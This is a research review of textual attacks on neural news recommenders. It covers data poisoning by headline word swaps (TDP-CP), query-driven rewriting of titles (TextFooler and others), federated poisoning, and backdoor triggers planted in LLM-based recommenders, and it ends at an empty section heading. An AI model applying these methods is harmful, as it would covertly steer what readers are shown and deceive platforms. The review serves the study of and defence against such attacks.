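# Textual attacks on neural news recommender systems

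## How does a neural news recommender rank an article from its text, and where can the text be tampered with?

A news recommender is software that selects and ranks articles for each reader of a news site or app. Aggregators such as Google News and Microsoft News carry far more stories each day than anyone could read, so the ranking determines much of what each reader sees. A neural news recommender uses a neural network to do this, and its main input is the text of the available articles and of the articles the reader has clicked before.

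A textual attack takes advantage of that: someone who controls an article's wording changes it so that the recommender ranks a chosen article, the target article, higher. The facts of the story can stay the same. The literature is small and recent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation*, swapped words in the headlines of old articles to corrupt a recommender's training, and knew of no earlier attack of quite that kind. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LANCE*, trained a language model to rewrite stories so that they rank higher. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, built a defence against such rewriting. All three teams worked offline, on logged clicks from a single company's news service.

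### From words to a ranked list

*Peeling Back the Layers* (Iana, Glavaš and Paulheim, 2024) describes the structure that nearly every system in this literature shares. A news encoder turns an article's text into a vector, a list of numbers. A user encoder combines the vectors of the articles a reader has clicked into one vector for that reader. A scoring function then compares the reader's vector with the vector of each candidate article, and the system sorts the candidates by score. The most common scoring function is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers at matching positions in the two vectors and adds up the results.

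In symbols, an article v with text t has the vector q, a reader u with click history H has the vector p, and the score is

s(u, v) = p · q.

Inside the news encoder there is usually a chain of smaller steps. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural News Recommendation with Attentive Multi-View Learning*, give a typical one. A lookup table supplies a vector for each word, and the next layer adjusts each word's vector in light of its neighbours. An attention layer then gives every word i a raw importance a(i) and converts it into a weight:

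α(i) = exp(a(i)) / Σ exp(a(j)), with the sum running over all words j.

The headline's vector is the weighted sum of its word vectors. In a headline about the Houston Rockets ending the year with a win, the team's name should get more weight than "with". Because the weights add up to one, replacing a single word with one that gets more weight also reduces the weight of every other word in the headline.

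An, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural News Recommendation with Long- and Short-term User Representations*, point out that a service can compute article and reader vectors in advance, and that a very simple scoring function, such as the dot product, then keeps delays low. This matters for attacks because when a publisher changes a headline, the service only has to recompute one vector, and the article's score can change for every reader at once.

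Training supplies the numbers inside the encoders. For each article that a reader clicked, the training procedure draws K articles that appeared in the same visit and that the reader passed over. K is usually four. The procedure then computes

p(click) = exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)),

where s⁺ is the score of the clicked article and the s⁻ are the scores of the others. The loss is −log p(click), so training pushes the scores of clicked articles above those of ignored ones. Only the gaps count: add 0.3 to all five scores and the probability stays the same. The yardstick is the click and nothing else. No term in this loss depends on whether a story is accurate or fair, and wording that resembles what people clicked in the past can earn a higher score on that ground alone.

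### What a rewrite does to the score

In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, though real vectors are much longer. Reader A has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and reader B has (0.2, 0.9). An article's vector is initially (0.5, 0.5), and rewriting the article changes it to (0.7, 0.4).

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original article | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Score of the rewritten article | 0.80 | 0.50 |
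| Score of a rival article | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Result of the rewrite | passes the rival | drops below the rival |

For A, the score rises from 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 before the rewrite to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.80 after it. The article gains one reader from this rewrite but loses the other.

The rewrite shifts the article by (0.2, −0.1), and each reader's score changes by the dot product of that shift with the reader's own vector, which gives +0.10 for A and −0.05 for B. Any reader whose second number is more than twice the first will score the rewritten article lower. An attacker who wants to raise the article's score across all readers can use the average reader, here (0.5, 0.75), for whom the score rises by 0.025. But each reader sees a ranking, which changes only if the article's score crosses a rival's, and the rivals close enough to cross differ from reader to reader. If A's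 rival had scored 0.85 instead of 0.75, the average would have risen by the same amount, but the attacker would have gained nothing with A and still lost B.

Which way should an attacker push? The answer is clearest for the simplest user encoder that Iana and colleagues tested, which takes the plain average of the vectors of a reader's N clicked articles. The score then works out as

s = (1/N) Σ (q · q(i)),

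the average of the candidate's dot products with each past click i. A rewrite gains with a reader when it moves the article towards the things that reader has already clicked. More elaborate user encoders weight the clicks unequally, though Iana and colleagues conclude that designers can simplify this part a great deal without losing accuracy, while the quality of the news encoder is crucial. If they are right, the ranking depends most on the very component that the publisher's text feeds.

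The toy case leaves out reading histories that contain the altered article. If a reader has already clicked an article, changing its text can move the reader's vector as well as the article's. Chen and colleagues account for this in their experiments by using the changed headline everywhere the article occurs, including in reading histories.

### Why news systems lean on text

Recommenders for films or products can often work without item descriptions. They give each item an ID, learn a vector for that ID from the people who bought or rated the item, and improve the vector as more data arrive. News articles go out of date too quickly for this. A story published this morning has no click history, and by the time it has one, few people still want to read it. An ID-based system would have to rank the new story using an untrained vector.

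The best evidence on this point comes from MIND, a public Microsoft dataset that most of the attack research also uses for testing. *MIND* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) sampled one million Microsoft News users who had each clicked at least five articles between 12 October and 22 November 2019. The dataset holds 161,013 English articles, about 15.8 million impressions and about 24.2 million clicks. An impression records which articles the homepage displayed during one visit and which of them the user clicked. Each article has a title, an abstract, a body and a category that editors assigned by hand. For more than 84.5% of the articles, less than two days passed between their first and last appearance in the logs.

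A text-based recommender avoids the problem because its news encoder can represent an article it has never processed before. The recommender can also handle new users. Wu and colleagues trained models on half of the users and tested them on all users, and the models performed almost as well on those whose clicks were left out of training. The approach would not be usable for news without this ability to handle new articles and users. But it also gives attackers an opening, because a new article has no click record that could outweigh its wording.

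An attacker needs to control only a small part of an article's text, because the title alone carries nearly all of the signal that these models can extract. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a recommender that used only titles reached an AUC of 66.22. (AUC is the chance, here on a scale of 0 to 100, that a clicked article scores above an unclicked one; guessing gives 50.) Bodies alone gave 66.32 and abstracts alone 64.17, while title, abstract, body, category and named entities together gave 67.60. The team stresses that bodies beat titles, but the margin is a tenth of a point, and the average title in MIND has 11.5 words, compared with 585 for the body. The title is also the part that an editor can change most easily.

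Many later studies use MIND-small, a random sample of 50,000 users according to RecZoo, a collection of recommendation datasets. Chen and colleagues count 94,057 users and 65,238 articles in its training and development files combined. Zhao and colleagues report the same totals, so they evidently used MIND-small too.

### Three models that keep coming back

Researchers typically test these attacks on three recommenders from 2019, which differ in their input and in how they represent the reader.

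NAML, the model from the attentive multi-view paper, uses an article's title, body, category and subcategory. It encodes each of these "views" separately, then applies attention a second time to weight the views for each article. If the title is vague, it gets a low weight and the model relies more on the body and category. The reader's vector is an attention-weighted sum of clicked articles, in which a story about basketball should count for more than a weather forecast that everyone clicks. The title view's weight depends on the title itself, so an attacker who rewrites the headline can change the weights of both the title and the category, even though the category label stays the same.

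NRMS uses only an article's title. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural News Recommendation with Multi-Head Self-Attention*, built it on self-attention, which recomputes each word's vector as a weighted mixture of all the words in the headline. "Multi-head" means that several such mixtures are computed in parallel. The user encoder repeats the procedure with clicked articles in place of words. Wu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original design ignores word position, so shuffling a headline would leave its vector unchanged, and an attacker could change it only by changing the words. This no longer holds when a full BERT model, which encodes word order, replaces the original word vectors.

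LSTUR takes an article's title, topic and subtopic as input, and focuses on modelling the reader. A recurrent network processes the user's recent clicks in order to produce a short-term vector, while a separate vector tied to the user's ID represents lasting interests. An and colleagues randomly mask the long-term vector during training so that the model can handle new users. LSTUR forms an article's vector by concatenating the title, topic and subtopic vectors. The dot product of the user and article vectors is therefore the sum of a title part and a topic part, and rewriting the headline can change only the title part.

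With only titles as input, to keep the comparison fair, NRMS reached an AUC of 67.76 on MIND, LSTUR 67.73 and NAML 66.86. General-purpose recommenders with hand-made text features did worse. DeepFM, for example, reached 60.30.

Each of these names can refer to several different models, because research teams rebuild the originals with different inputs and a different underlying language model.

| | Original papers (2019) | Zhao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
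|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | title, body, category, subcategory | title and abstract as the main text | title and category |
| NRMS | title | title | title and category |
| LSTUR | title, topic, subtopic | title and topic category | title and category |
| Source of word vectors | GloVe, a fixed vocabulary of pretrained word vectors, as the starting point | BERT-base, fine-tuned on clicks | BERT token embeddings, frozen, under encoders that do train |

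BERT, a language model from 2018, produces vectors for words in context. A recommender can keep BERT's parameters frozen or fine-tune them, which means they continue to change while the recommender learns from clicks. Wu and colleagues found in the MIND paper that BERT improved all three recommenders and that fine-tuning improved them further. As a compromise, Iana and colleagues fine-tune only the last four layers of their language models.

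This difference matters for attacks. Zhao and colleagues can rewrite both the title and the abstract of a story for NAML, about 55 words in an average MIND article, while Chen and colleagues' version of NAML lets the attacker change only the title. Neither team tests the same attack on both a fine-tuned and a frozen encoder, so it is hard to tell how much of any disagreement between their results comes from the attack and how much from the model attacked.

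Newer recommenders mostly add large language models to this basic design rather than replace it. *A Survey on LLM-based News Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that switching from older news encoders to BERT-type ones brought an improvement of about 3%. Generative models are used to supply background information that the article lacks, build richer article vectors, or rewrite headlines to suit users. Chen and colleagues mention work from 2025 on the noise these additions introduce. A platform that uses a model to rewrite headlines cannot treat machine-written wording as a sign of tampering, which complicates any defence that looks for it. Attack studies lag behind these systems, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues still test on NAML, NRMS and LSTUR.

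### Two points of attack

An attacker can reach the pipeline through the training data or through the target article itself.

The first route is data poisoning. The attacker alters articles that people have already clicked, leaves the target article untouched, and waits for the platform to retrain its recommender on the altered texts. In the toy case, retraining changes the encoders, which can shift the positions of the readers, the target and its rivals. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know when retraining will happen. This is a serious handicap because retraining has to happen while the target is still available to recommend, which for most news is only a day or two.

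A rewriting attack leaves the trained recommender alone. The attacker changes the text of the target article, the existing news encoder gives it a new vector, and the ranking follows. Zhao and colleagues state the goal as an inequality. If R(t, u) is the rank of text t for reader u, with 1 at the top of the list, the attacker looks for a new text t′ such that

R(t′, u) < R(t, u).

Chen and colleagues let this attacker change an article's headline but not its category, the click labels, the identities of users or the set of competing articles. The attacker should also keep the headline's original meaning, which separates the attack from plain fabrication and makes it harder to object to.

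Both kinds of study focus on raising an article's rank. Zhang and colleagues treat lowering an article's rank as a special case, because an attacker can do it by promoting competing articles.

### How much the attacker has to know

The attacks also differ in what the attacker needs. The most demanding require access to the internals of the victim recommender, the system under attack. An attacker who has the news encoder can compute directly how a change of wording will move the article's vector. ATR-2FT, an attack from product recommendation, works this way in the version that Zhao and colleagues adapted for news.

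Rank feedback requires less access. The attacker submits a text, observes its rank and tries again. Some attacks must repeat this process for every article they promote, and Zhao and colleagues left one such method out of their comparison because no ranks are available for an unpublished story. Their own attack, LANCE, trains on the ranks of 3,000 older articles and of trial rewrites of them, and then needs no feedback on the new articles. Assuming that an attacker can see ranks at all is still generous, because an ordinary publisher can count page views but does not normally see its story's rank on each reader's list.

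An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the victim recommender can train a surrogate model, a recommender that stands in for the real one. Zhang and colleagues do this with two recommenders that differ from the victims. But they assume the attacker has every user's complete click history and can choose freely among all the articles those users have read. This assumption fits an intruder or an insider at the platform better than a single news outlet.

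Finally, the attacker may know nothing about the target recommender. Anyone can ask a language model for a more attractive headline. A stronger method is to train a rewriter on one recommender and use it against another, as Zhao and colleagues did across NAML, NRMS and LSTUR. This is a limited test of attacks on unseen recommenders, since all three were trained on the same MIND clicks and used BERT-base as their encoder. A commercial system with different data and a different encoder would be harder to attack.

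### Why no fake accounts are necessary

Most earlier research on manipulating recommenders concerns fake users. In a shilling attack, the attacker registers many accounts and has them click or rate to favour the target item. This also works on news sites, but it leaves traces in the accounts' behaviour, and platforms have had time to prepare. Zhang and colleagues list two kinds of defence, which are detectors that flag suspicious accounts and adversarial training, which trains the recommender on such poisoned data.

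A publisher who rewrites a headline doesn't need fake accounts, because the text goes directly into the news encoder and the publisher already has the right to supply it. Zhao (2025), in *From Enhancement to Exploitation*, names this authority to edit as one reason why textual attacks are harder to detect than the older kind. A detector that searches the click logs for strange users will find nothing, because all the accounts and clicks are genuine and only the text has been manipulated. The edit itself isn't suspicious either, since newsrooms revise headlines all day for honest reasons. The older defences fail because they protect the click data rather than the text, although the general idea of adversarial training does carry over to text, and later defences use it.

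### How studies measure an attack

The experiments score each article before and after the change and compare the two lists. No live reader takes part. These are the usual measures, some of which the papers define in different ways:

- Boost success rate (BSR) is the share of cases in which the target article ranks higher after the attack.
- Average rank is the mean position of the target articles over all readers, so a lower number is better for the attacker.
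- Rank gain is the number of places that a target article climbs on average.
- Exposure@K measures how often target articles get into readers' top K recommendations, with K set to 50 in both LANCE and PACT.
- Appear@K is the share of all those top-K places that target articles occupy.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the target's rank, so a move from second place to first counts for vastly more than a climb of thousands of places far down the list.
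- Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a language model, and it serves as a rough test of whether a rewrite sounds natural.
- BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore estimate how close a rewrite stays to the original, the first two by shared wording and the third by comparing vectors.
- AUC and nDCG measure how well the recommender still predicts clicks overall, with nDCG giving extra credit for clicked articles near the top; a sharp fall in either could alert the platform.

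## How can small edits to articles people have already read corrupt a recommender's training?

Suppose an attacker wants to promote a story about a glacier. Last week many people clicked on a story with "lake" in its headline, and the attacker now changes that word to "glacier". The click log stays the same, but the platform's data now pair those clicks with a headline containing "glacier". Because training raises the scores of clicked articles, the retrained news encoder will tend to give "glacier" a vector that scores well with readers like those who clicked. After enough such edits, the story the attacker wants to promote should start higher on those readers' lists, even though its own text hasn't been changed.

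### Misfiled stories at Le Soir

Before anyone had tried this on a news recommender, Descampe, Massart and colleagues in Belgium tested a related weakness in *Automated News Recommendation in front of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They collected more than 5,000 articles from the newspaper Le Soir and trained classifiers to assign each one to a section, such as Economy or Sports. Their prototype recommender uses these labels and the reader's preferences to score each article. The two best classifiers were right about 85% of the time.

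The team then looked for the smallest edits that would change a label. In a story about protecting livestock from wolves, replacing "This" with "Normally, this" was enough to move it from national news to the economy section. For half the articles, an attacker would have to change about 6% of the text to reach the nearest wrong section and about 15% to reach the most distant one. For some, changing less than 1% was enough.

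All of these edits were made to the article being classified, after training had finished. Descampe and colleagues discuss poisoning but do not test it. In the attack they describe, someone edits the training articles to shift the classifier's boundary between two sections, so that it assigns an unaltered article to the wrong one. They consider this harder than editing a new article, because the operator can inspect training data offline, whereas new articles usually go straight into the system.

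Descampe and colleagues propose "robust accountability", which requires that outsiders can verify that an algorithm follows its published criteria, and also that the algorithm behaves as described when someone is manipulating the data. Much of the debate on algorithms in journalism treats the first requirement, transparency, as sufficient. They argue that an algorithm can pass every transparency check and still produce whatever a third party wants once that party controls the input. Transparency can even help attackers by showing them which words to change.

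### The attack as a problem with a budget

Zhang and colleagues call their attack TDP-CP (targeted data poisoning with content perturbation). Each edit replaces one word in the headline of an already read article with one word from the target's headline. The attacker looks for the list of edits E that solves

maximise MRR(target) after retraining on the edited articles, subject to C(E) ≤ B.

MRR is the target's mean reciprocal rank over all readers, C(E) is the total risk of exposure, and B is the most risk the attacker will accept. The risk of a single edit is

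C(edit) = freq(o) + D(w, w*).

The formula includes freq(o), the share of users who clicked the edited article o, because a change to a widely read story is more likely to attract attention. D(w, w*) is the distance between the old word w and the new word w*. Zhang and colleagues measure it as the cosine distance between the words' GloVe vectors, divided by two so that it runs from 0 to 1. The total risk is the sum over all edits.

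### How the attack chooses its edits

TDP-CP treats the attack as a sequence of decisions. The state consists of the current versions of the read articles and the remaining budget, and each action is one more edit. The sequence ends when the budget cannot cover another edit or the number of edits reaches a fixed maximum. The reward is the target's MRR after the whole sequence. A neural network called a deep Q-network learns from 2,000 practice sequences to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. The order and combination of edits matter because edits can overlap, so two swaps that teach the recommender the same association are hardly better than one.

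In the full MIND dataset, which has 161,013 articles with headlines averaging 11.5 words, an attacker could pair any word of any headline with any word of the target's, giving about 21 million options at every step. TDP-CP narrows the search with two levels of binary trees. The leaves of the upper tree are the read articles. At each fork, starting from the root, the program compares the network's output with a learned vector for each of the two branches and follows the better match, until it reaches an article. A second tree below that article leads to a word swap in the same way. For A articles with headlines of L words, this reduces the search from the order of A × L² options to the order of log A + 2 log L left-or-right choices, or about 25 in the MIND example.

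A shortcut like this only works if neighbouring leaves have similar effects, so that a wrong turn near the bottom costs little. Zhang and colleagues therefore order the articles by

effectiveness = freq(o) / D(o, target),

and order word swaps by a similar ratio. On NRMS, the headline-only recommender, they compared the ordered tree with a randomly ordered one and with no tree at all, and the ordered tree did far better for the same amount of training.

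Their reasoning for the ratio is muddled, though. They say that articles close to the target contribute less to the attack, yet dividing by distance ranks those articles higher. The ratio makes more sense as popularity per unit of cost, which is how they describe it when they introduce their baselines. Even then, it becomes infinite when the old and new words are identical, although swapping a word for itself does nothing.

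### Estimating the effect without retraining

The Q-network needs a reward for every practice sequence, but the attacker can't see the victim recommender. TDP-CP uses a surrogate that gives equal weight to the scores of two other models trained on the same data: LSTUR and NPA, a 2019 recommender whose attention weights depend on the individual reader. Retraining even these two for each practice sequence would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the outcome with an influence function, a tool from statistics that predicts how a fitted model would change if some training examples counted slightly more. Their formula is

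dF/dε ≈ −∇F · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇L(u), with the sum running over the readers u who clicked the edited article.

- F is the predicted probability that a reader clicks the target, and ε is the extra weight that those readers' clicks receive in training.
- L(u) is the training loss on reader u's clicks. Its gradient ∇L(u) is the direction in which a change of the model's parameters would increase that loss fastest.
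- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Multiplying by its inverse turns a push on the parameters into an actual movement, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply.
- ∇F converts that movement into a change in the target's click probability. The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient.

The Hessian of a neural network is too large to invert, so TDP-CP approximates the product of H⁻¹ and the gradients with a method from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). That paper also showed that small changes to training data can be enough to steer a model. It tested a classifier of dog and fish photographs, trained on 1,800 images with all but its top layer frozen. An invisible change to one training image reversed the prediction for 335 of 591 test images, and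 changes to ten training images reversed all but one.

The formula in TDP-CP has a gap, however: the new word does not appear in it. It answers the question of what would happen if the readers of this article counted for more, when the attacker needs to know what would happen if the article's headline were different. Koh and Liang give a separate formula for a changed input, in which the parameters move by an amount proportional to

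−H⁻¹ (∇L(edited example) − ∇L(original example)).

Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' version assigns the same effect to every swap in a given headline, because the set of readers is the same each time. It could therefore help the Q-network choose an article but not a word. Their code may compute the gradients on the edited text, which would make the estimate depend on the word, but they don't say so in the paper. Koh and Liang had not tested attacks on discrete data such as words.

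The formula probably came from a different kind of attack. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same one for LOKI, which inserts fake users into an online shop's data. A reweighting formula suits that case because adding a record amounts to raising its weight from zero to 1/N, where N is the number of records, but it doesn't suit changes to an existing record as directly.

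Zhang and colleagues report that their program's estimates agreed 98.7% on average with the results of real retraining across three recommenders. They also report that it cut the time needed to compute each reward from 53–60 seconds to about 1.4 seconds. They describe this as a nearly 50-fold gain, but the speedup calculated from their timings is 39- to 42-fold.

An agreement of 98.7% is surprisingly high. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with retraining on several image datasets and a small table of flower measurements. For a tiny network on the flower data, the two rankings of training examples had a correlation of 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. *If Influence Functions are the Answer,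 Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the estimates often match retraining poorly in neural networks, but are good approximations of, roughly, the result of changing the loss on one example while holding the model close to its current state. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), in its review of known errors, mentions that the method also assumes the effects of examples in a group simply add up. This matters for TDP-CP because it needs the joint effect of up to thirty edits, each of which affects everyone who clicked the article.

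The high figure has two likely explanations. One is that the "real" retraining may have been a short continuation from the existing parameters, since less than a minute is very little time to train a news recommender from scratch. According to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), a brief continuation on a changed loss is the case that influence functions can predict. The other is that the measure is lenient. Zhang and colleagues do not define their percentage, and if it is the relative error in MRR, predicting no change at all would be 97% accurate for random edits to DeepFM's training data.

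### How far the target rises

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues drew 500 target articles from MIND's validation set and allowed at most 30 edits with a risk budget of 40. They attacked DeepFM, NAML and NRMS. The heuristic baseline takes the articles and word swaps with the highest effectiveness ratios. The table gives the target's average MRR.

| | DeepFM | NAML | NRMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.163 |
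| Random edits | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.176 |
| Heuristic edits | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| TDP-CP | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.328 |

The attack raised MRR by 56% on DeepFM, 91% on NAML and 101% on NRMS. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result on DeepFM to its poorer use of individual words. The choice of edits matters, because random edits barely changed MRR and slightly lowered it on NAML.

But the heuristic, which needs only click counts and word vectors, achieved between 54% and 64% of TDP-CP's improvement without a surrogate, Q-network or influence function. The learned attack still beats it by 15% to 30%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the heuristic wasting its budget on edits that duplicate one another.

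The averages cover all 500 targets, including 350 that were used to train the Q-network. The paper doesn't report how well the network does on the 75 held-out test articles alone. It also doesn't report the recommender's overall accuracy after the attack, so we can't tell whether a platform would notice a decline. The MRR values are meaningful only within this experiment. Before the attack, the targets had the MRR expected of an article placed at random in a list of about 19 to 25, so the lists were probably short and the results can't be compared with ranks from longer lists.

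Using a surrogate does not seem to have weakened the attack. When Zhang and colleagues reran it with the true victim in the surrogate's place, TDP-CP's MRR differed by at most 0.003. (Their text gives the largest change for any method as 0.05, but the largest in their table is 0.005.) That 0.005 is in the row with no attack, where no surrogate is used, so differences of this size are probably noise. The attacker's models were trained on the victim's own click data, so a surrogate trained on different readers would be a harder test.

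### Can the budget run out?

Each of the two parts of the risk formula lies between 0 and 1, so one edit adds at most 2 to the total risk, and thirty edits add at most 60. To exceed a budget of 40, thirty edits would have to add more than 1.33 each on average. Even if every new word were as distant as the measure allows, the edited articles would need to have been read, on average, by more than a third of all users.

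Nothing close to that happens in MIND. By Wu and colleagues' totals for the full dataset, the average article has about 150 clicks from a million users, a frequency of 0.00015. Two unrelated words, whose vectors are at right angles, are 0.5 apart. Thirty swaps of unrelated words in ordinary articles would use about 15 of the budget, so the budget would never limit the edits.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that the budget did constrain the attack. When they varied both limits on NRMS, the limit on edits was the main constraint at first, and the budget became the main constraint as more edits were allowed. In other experiments, adding the frequency term to the risk formula shifted the attack towards less popular articles, and it needed more edits to reach the same 80% improvement. Adding the distance term shifted it towards more similar words, though it still rarely used the most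 similar quarter, because a near-synonym barely changes the headline. Risk affects the method only through the budget, so these shifts could not have happened if the budget never ran out. The program must have measured risk on a different scale from the printed one. The paper's claim to promote articles with "a limited exposure budget" depends on how strict the limit was, which nobody can judge without that scale.

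The formula is also a poor measure of how likely the edits are to be noticed. GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as opposites such as "wins" and "loses" can. A swap with a low score may therefore reverse a story's meaning or make the headline ungrammatical. Ten swaps in one headline would surely be easier to spot than ten spread over ten equally popular articles, but the formula scores them no higher. Zhang and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the altered headlines.

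### What the attacker would need

Zhang and colleagues take the assumption that the attacker has all click histories from LOKI, where it was more plausible. Zhang, Li and colleagues used purchases and reviews of beauty products from Amazon, where any visitor can read the reviews, whereas a news service does not publish what its users click. TDP-CP's list of the attacker's capabilities omits the power to edit articles that people have already read, though the attack requires it. A single publisher could change only its own stories, and how well the attack would work under that limit is untested. An intruder or employee who could edit the whole archive would have simpler ways to promote a story.

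The attack also depends on how the platform stores its data. If it keeps each headline as people saw it when they clicked, later edits never enter the training set. If it uses the current text, timing is still a problem, because retraining an online system once takes from a few hours to days, according to the LOKI paper. TDP-CP would be better suited to a topic that stays in the news for weeks than to a single story, but Zhang and colleagues tested only single stories.

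### Poisoning since 2022

Chen and colleagues were still citing TDP-CP in November 2026, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on news. Later poisoning studies have mostly either corrupted different data or attacked a different kind of recommender.

In federated learning, readers' devices train the recommender on their own clicks and send only the parameter updates to a server. Yi, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *UA-FedRec*, assumed that an attacker controls 1% of the devices and wants to ruin the recommendations for everyone. Their attack corrupts the updates directly by pushing the vectors of similar headlines apart, pulling those of dissimilar ones together, and moving the user encoder in the wrong direction. It also exaggerates how much data the malicious devices hold. On MIND, the attack reduced the AUC of NRMS from 66.7 to 55.8, not far above chance. It still reduced the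 AUC to 56.0 when the attacker had only a tenth of the headlines.

Yi and colleagues instead had the same 1% of devices falsify their training data, such as by reversing click labels or clicking only on unpopular news. NRMS stayed within 0.1 of its original AUC. This result isn't evidence against TDP-CP, because none of these attacks changed an article's wording or was designed to promote a particular story. In a federated system, the server and the devices share the same article texts, so an edited headline should reach every device that trains on it, and honest devices would then produce the corrupted updates themselves. This attack remains untested. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025), a study of targeted promotion, leaves content-based recommenders to future work.

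Training text can also be corrupted without an attacker. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (2025) reports that adding machine-written articles to the training data narrowed real news's lead over fake news.

Other studies attack recommenders built on large language models, for products, films, music or games rather than news. Nazary and di Noia (2025), in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, use "poisoning" for small edits to the target item's own description, so their method is closer to a rewriting attack. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), simple text edits to a target item promoted it further when the attacker had also planted false user histories in the training data. Histories built from generic recipes gave small, uneven gains,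 while those designed with a surrogate model gave the best results on all three datasets.

For news, the most relevant of these attacks may be a backdoor. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, inserted a short trigger such as "5v" into some item titles and created fake users who chose those items. With 1% of the training data poisoned, adding the trigger to a randomly chosen item made the recommender select it in at least 95.7% of tests on music, film and game data, and accuracy on ordinary items hardly changed. The trigger works on any item, including one published after training, so an attacker could plant it once and use it on each day's stories. TDP-CP's edits, by contrast, are made for one target, which may be stale before the platform retrains. However, the backdoor again needs fake accounts, and a stray "5v" in a headline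 is far more noticeable than an ordinary word.

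## What did rewriting attacks on product recommenders establish, and why do they weaken on news?

An attacker who rewrites the promoted item does not have to wait for the platform to retrain its recommender. Researchers first developed these attacks for online shops, because sellers write their own product titles and descriptions. The attacks on news build on three methods, all first released in 2024, which differ in how the attacker finds wording that ranks higher. TextRecAttack tests one edit after another on the recommender. ATR trains a language model against the recommender's scoring function. TextSimu imitates products that are already popular.

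### Trial and error

In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, the study behind TextRecAttack, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first tried to make product titles more appealing by adding words such as "amazing" and "best" to the end. They tested this on four recommenders built on language models, but the results table for one is an exact copy of another's. The remaining three recommenders, one of which they tested both with and without fine-tuning on shop data, give twelve results across three categories of Amazon products. The added words hurt the products in nine of these, had no effect in one, and helped in two, by at most 3.3%. Asking GPT-3.5 for a catchier title helped in nine of the twelve, by at most 27%.

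Zhao and colleagues found that negative and neutral rewrites work better than positive ones on news, and they cite the same study for the claim that positive descriptions work better for products. The study's figures mostly show the opposite, so news may be less unusual in this respect than they suggest.

What did work was trial and error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took four attacks that other researchers had designed to fool text classifiers and gave them a new goal, which was to raise the product's exposure. They define exposure as the share of users who have the product in their top 50 recommendations. One of the four, TextFooler, swaps words for near-synonyms:

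1. The program ranks the words in the title by how much each one affects the result.
2. Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 others with similar vectors. It discards those that are the wrong part of speech, and any that would move the title's overall meaning too far from the original.
3. It tries the remaining versions on the recommender, keeps the best one and goes on to the next word. It stops when exposure has risen by 0.05 or when it has no more words to try.

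BertAttack works similarly but takes its replacements from BERT, while DeepWordBug introduces typos and PuncAttack inserts punctuation. None of these attacks requires knowledge of the model's internals, but they all need a lot of feedback for every item, because each query returns the product's average exposure over a random tenth of all users.

With this feedback, TextFooler needed about 87 to 116 queries per product to roughly quadruple exposure on Recformer, a recommender that represents each product as a sentence and had been fine-tuned on shop data. Fake accounts were far less effective. On the toy data, adding 1,000 of them, or 5% of the number of real users, raised exposure from 0.0042 to 0.0048, while TextFooler raised it to 0.0173. The recommender's overall accuracy hardly changed under TextFooler, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack.

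Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the altered titles as acceptable or even imperceptible to people, but they tested this only with automatic measures. Customers might have noticed the changes, since TextFooler changed three to five words per title on average and product titles are short. In the paper's examples, a toy from the "Little People" range became "Little Inhabitants", and a "Smart Tablet" became a "Canny Table". Exposure rose about sixfold for the toy and tenfold for the tablet, but "Canny Table" no longer describes the product. A news editor would probably reject a comparable headline.

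An appendix to the paper reports a test on news that later studies rarely mention. On MIND-small, again with a fine-tuned Recformer, TextFooler raised the average exposure of target articles from 0.0072 to 0.0456, using about 102 queries per article. BertAttack reached 0.0418, and the two character-level attacks reached about 0.027. TextFooler's relative increase was larger on news than on any product category with the fine-tuned model. However, Recformer is not a typical news recommender, and the paper does not measure how natural the altered headlines were. The set of articles also seems to have been small. Average exposure over all articles equals 50 divided by the number of articles, so the starting value implies about 7,000 articles, whereas Chen and colleagues rank 42,416.

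So trial and error can work on news text, but the feedback is hard to get. An unpublished article has no ranks, and testing after publication would not help much. If a story circulates for two days, trying 102 versions means changing the headline every 28 minutes, and the attacker would have to learn where each version ranked for thousands of readers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could optimise titles on one recommender and reuse them on another. Between Recformer and TALLRec, which use different language models, titles optimised for either one did worse than the originals on the other in all three product categories. The attack carried over only between recommenders built on the same language model, LLaMA. Zhao and colleagues later transferred their attack between three news recommenders, but all three use BERT-base, so their success does not contradict this result.

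### Training a writer against the scoring function

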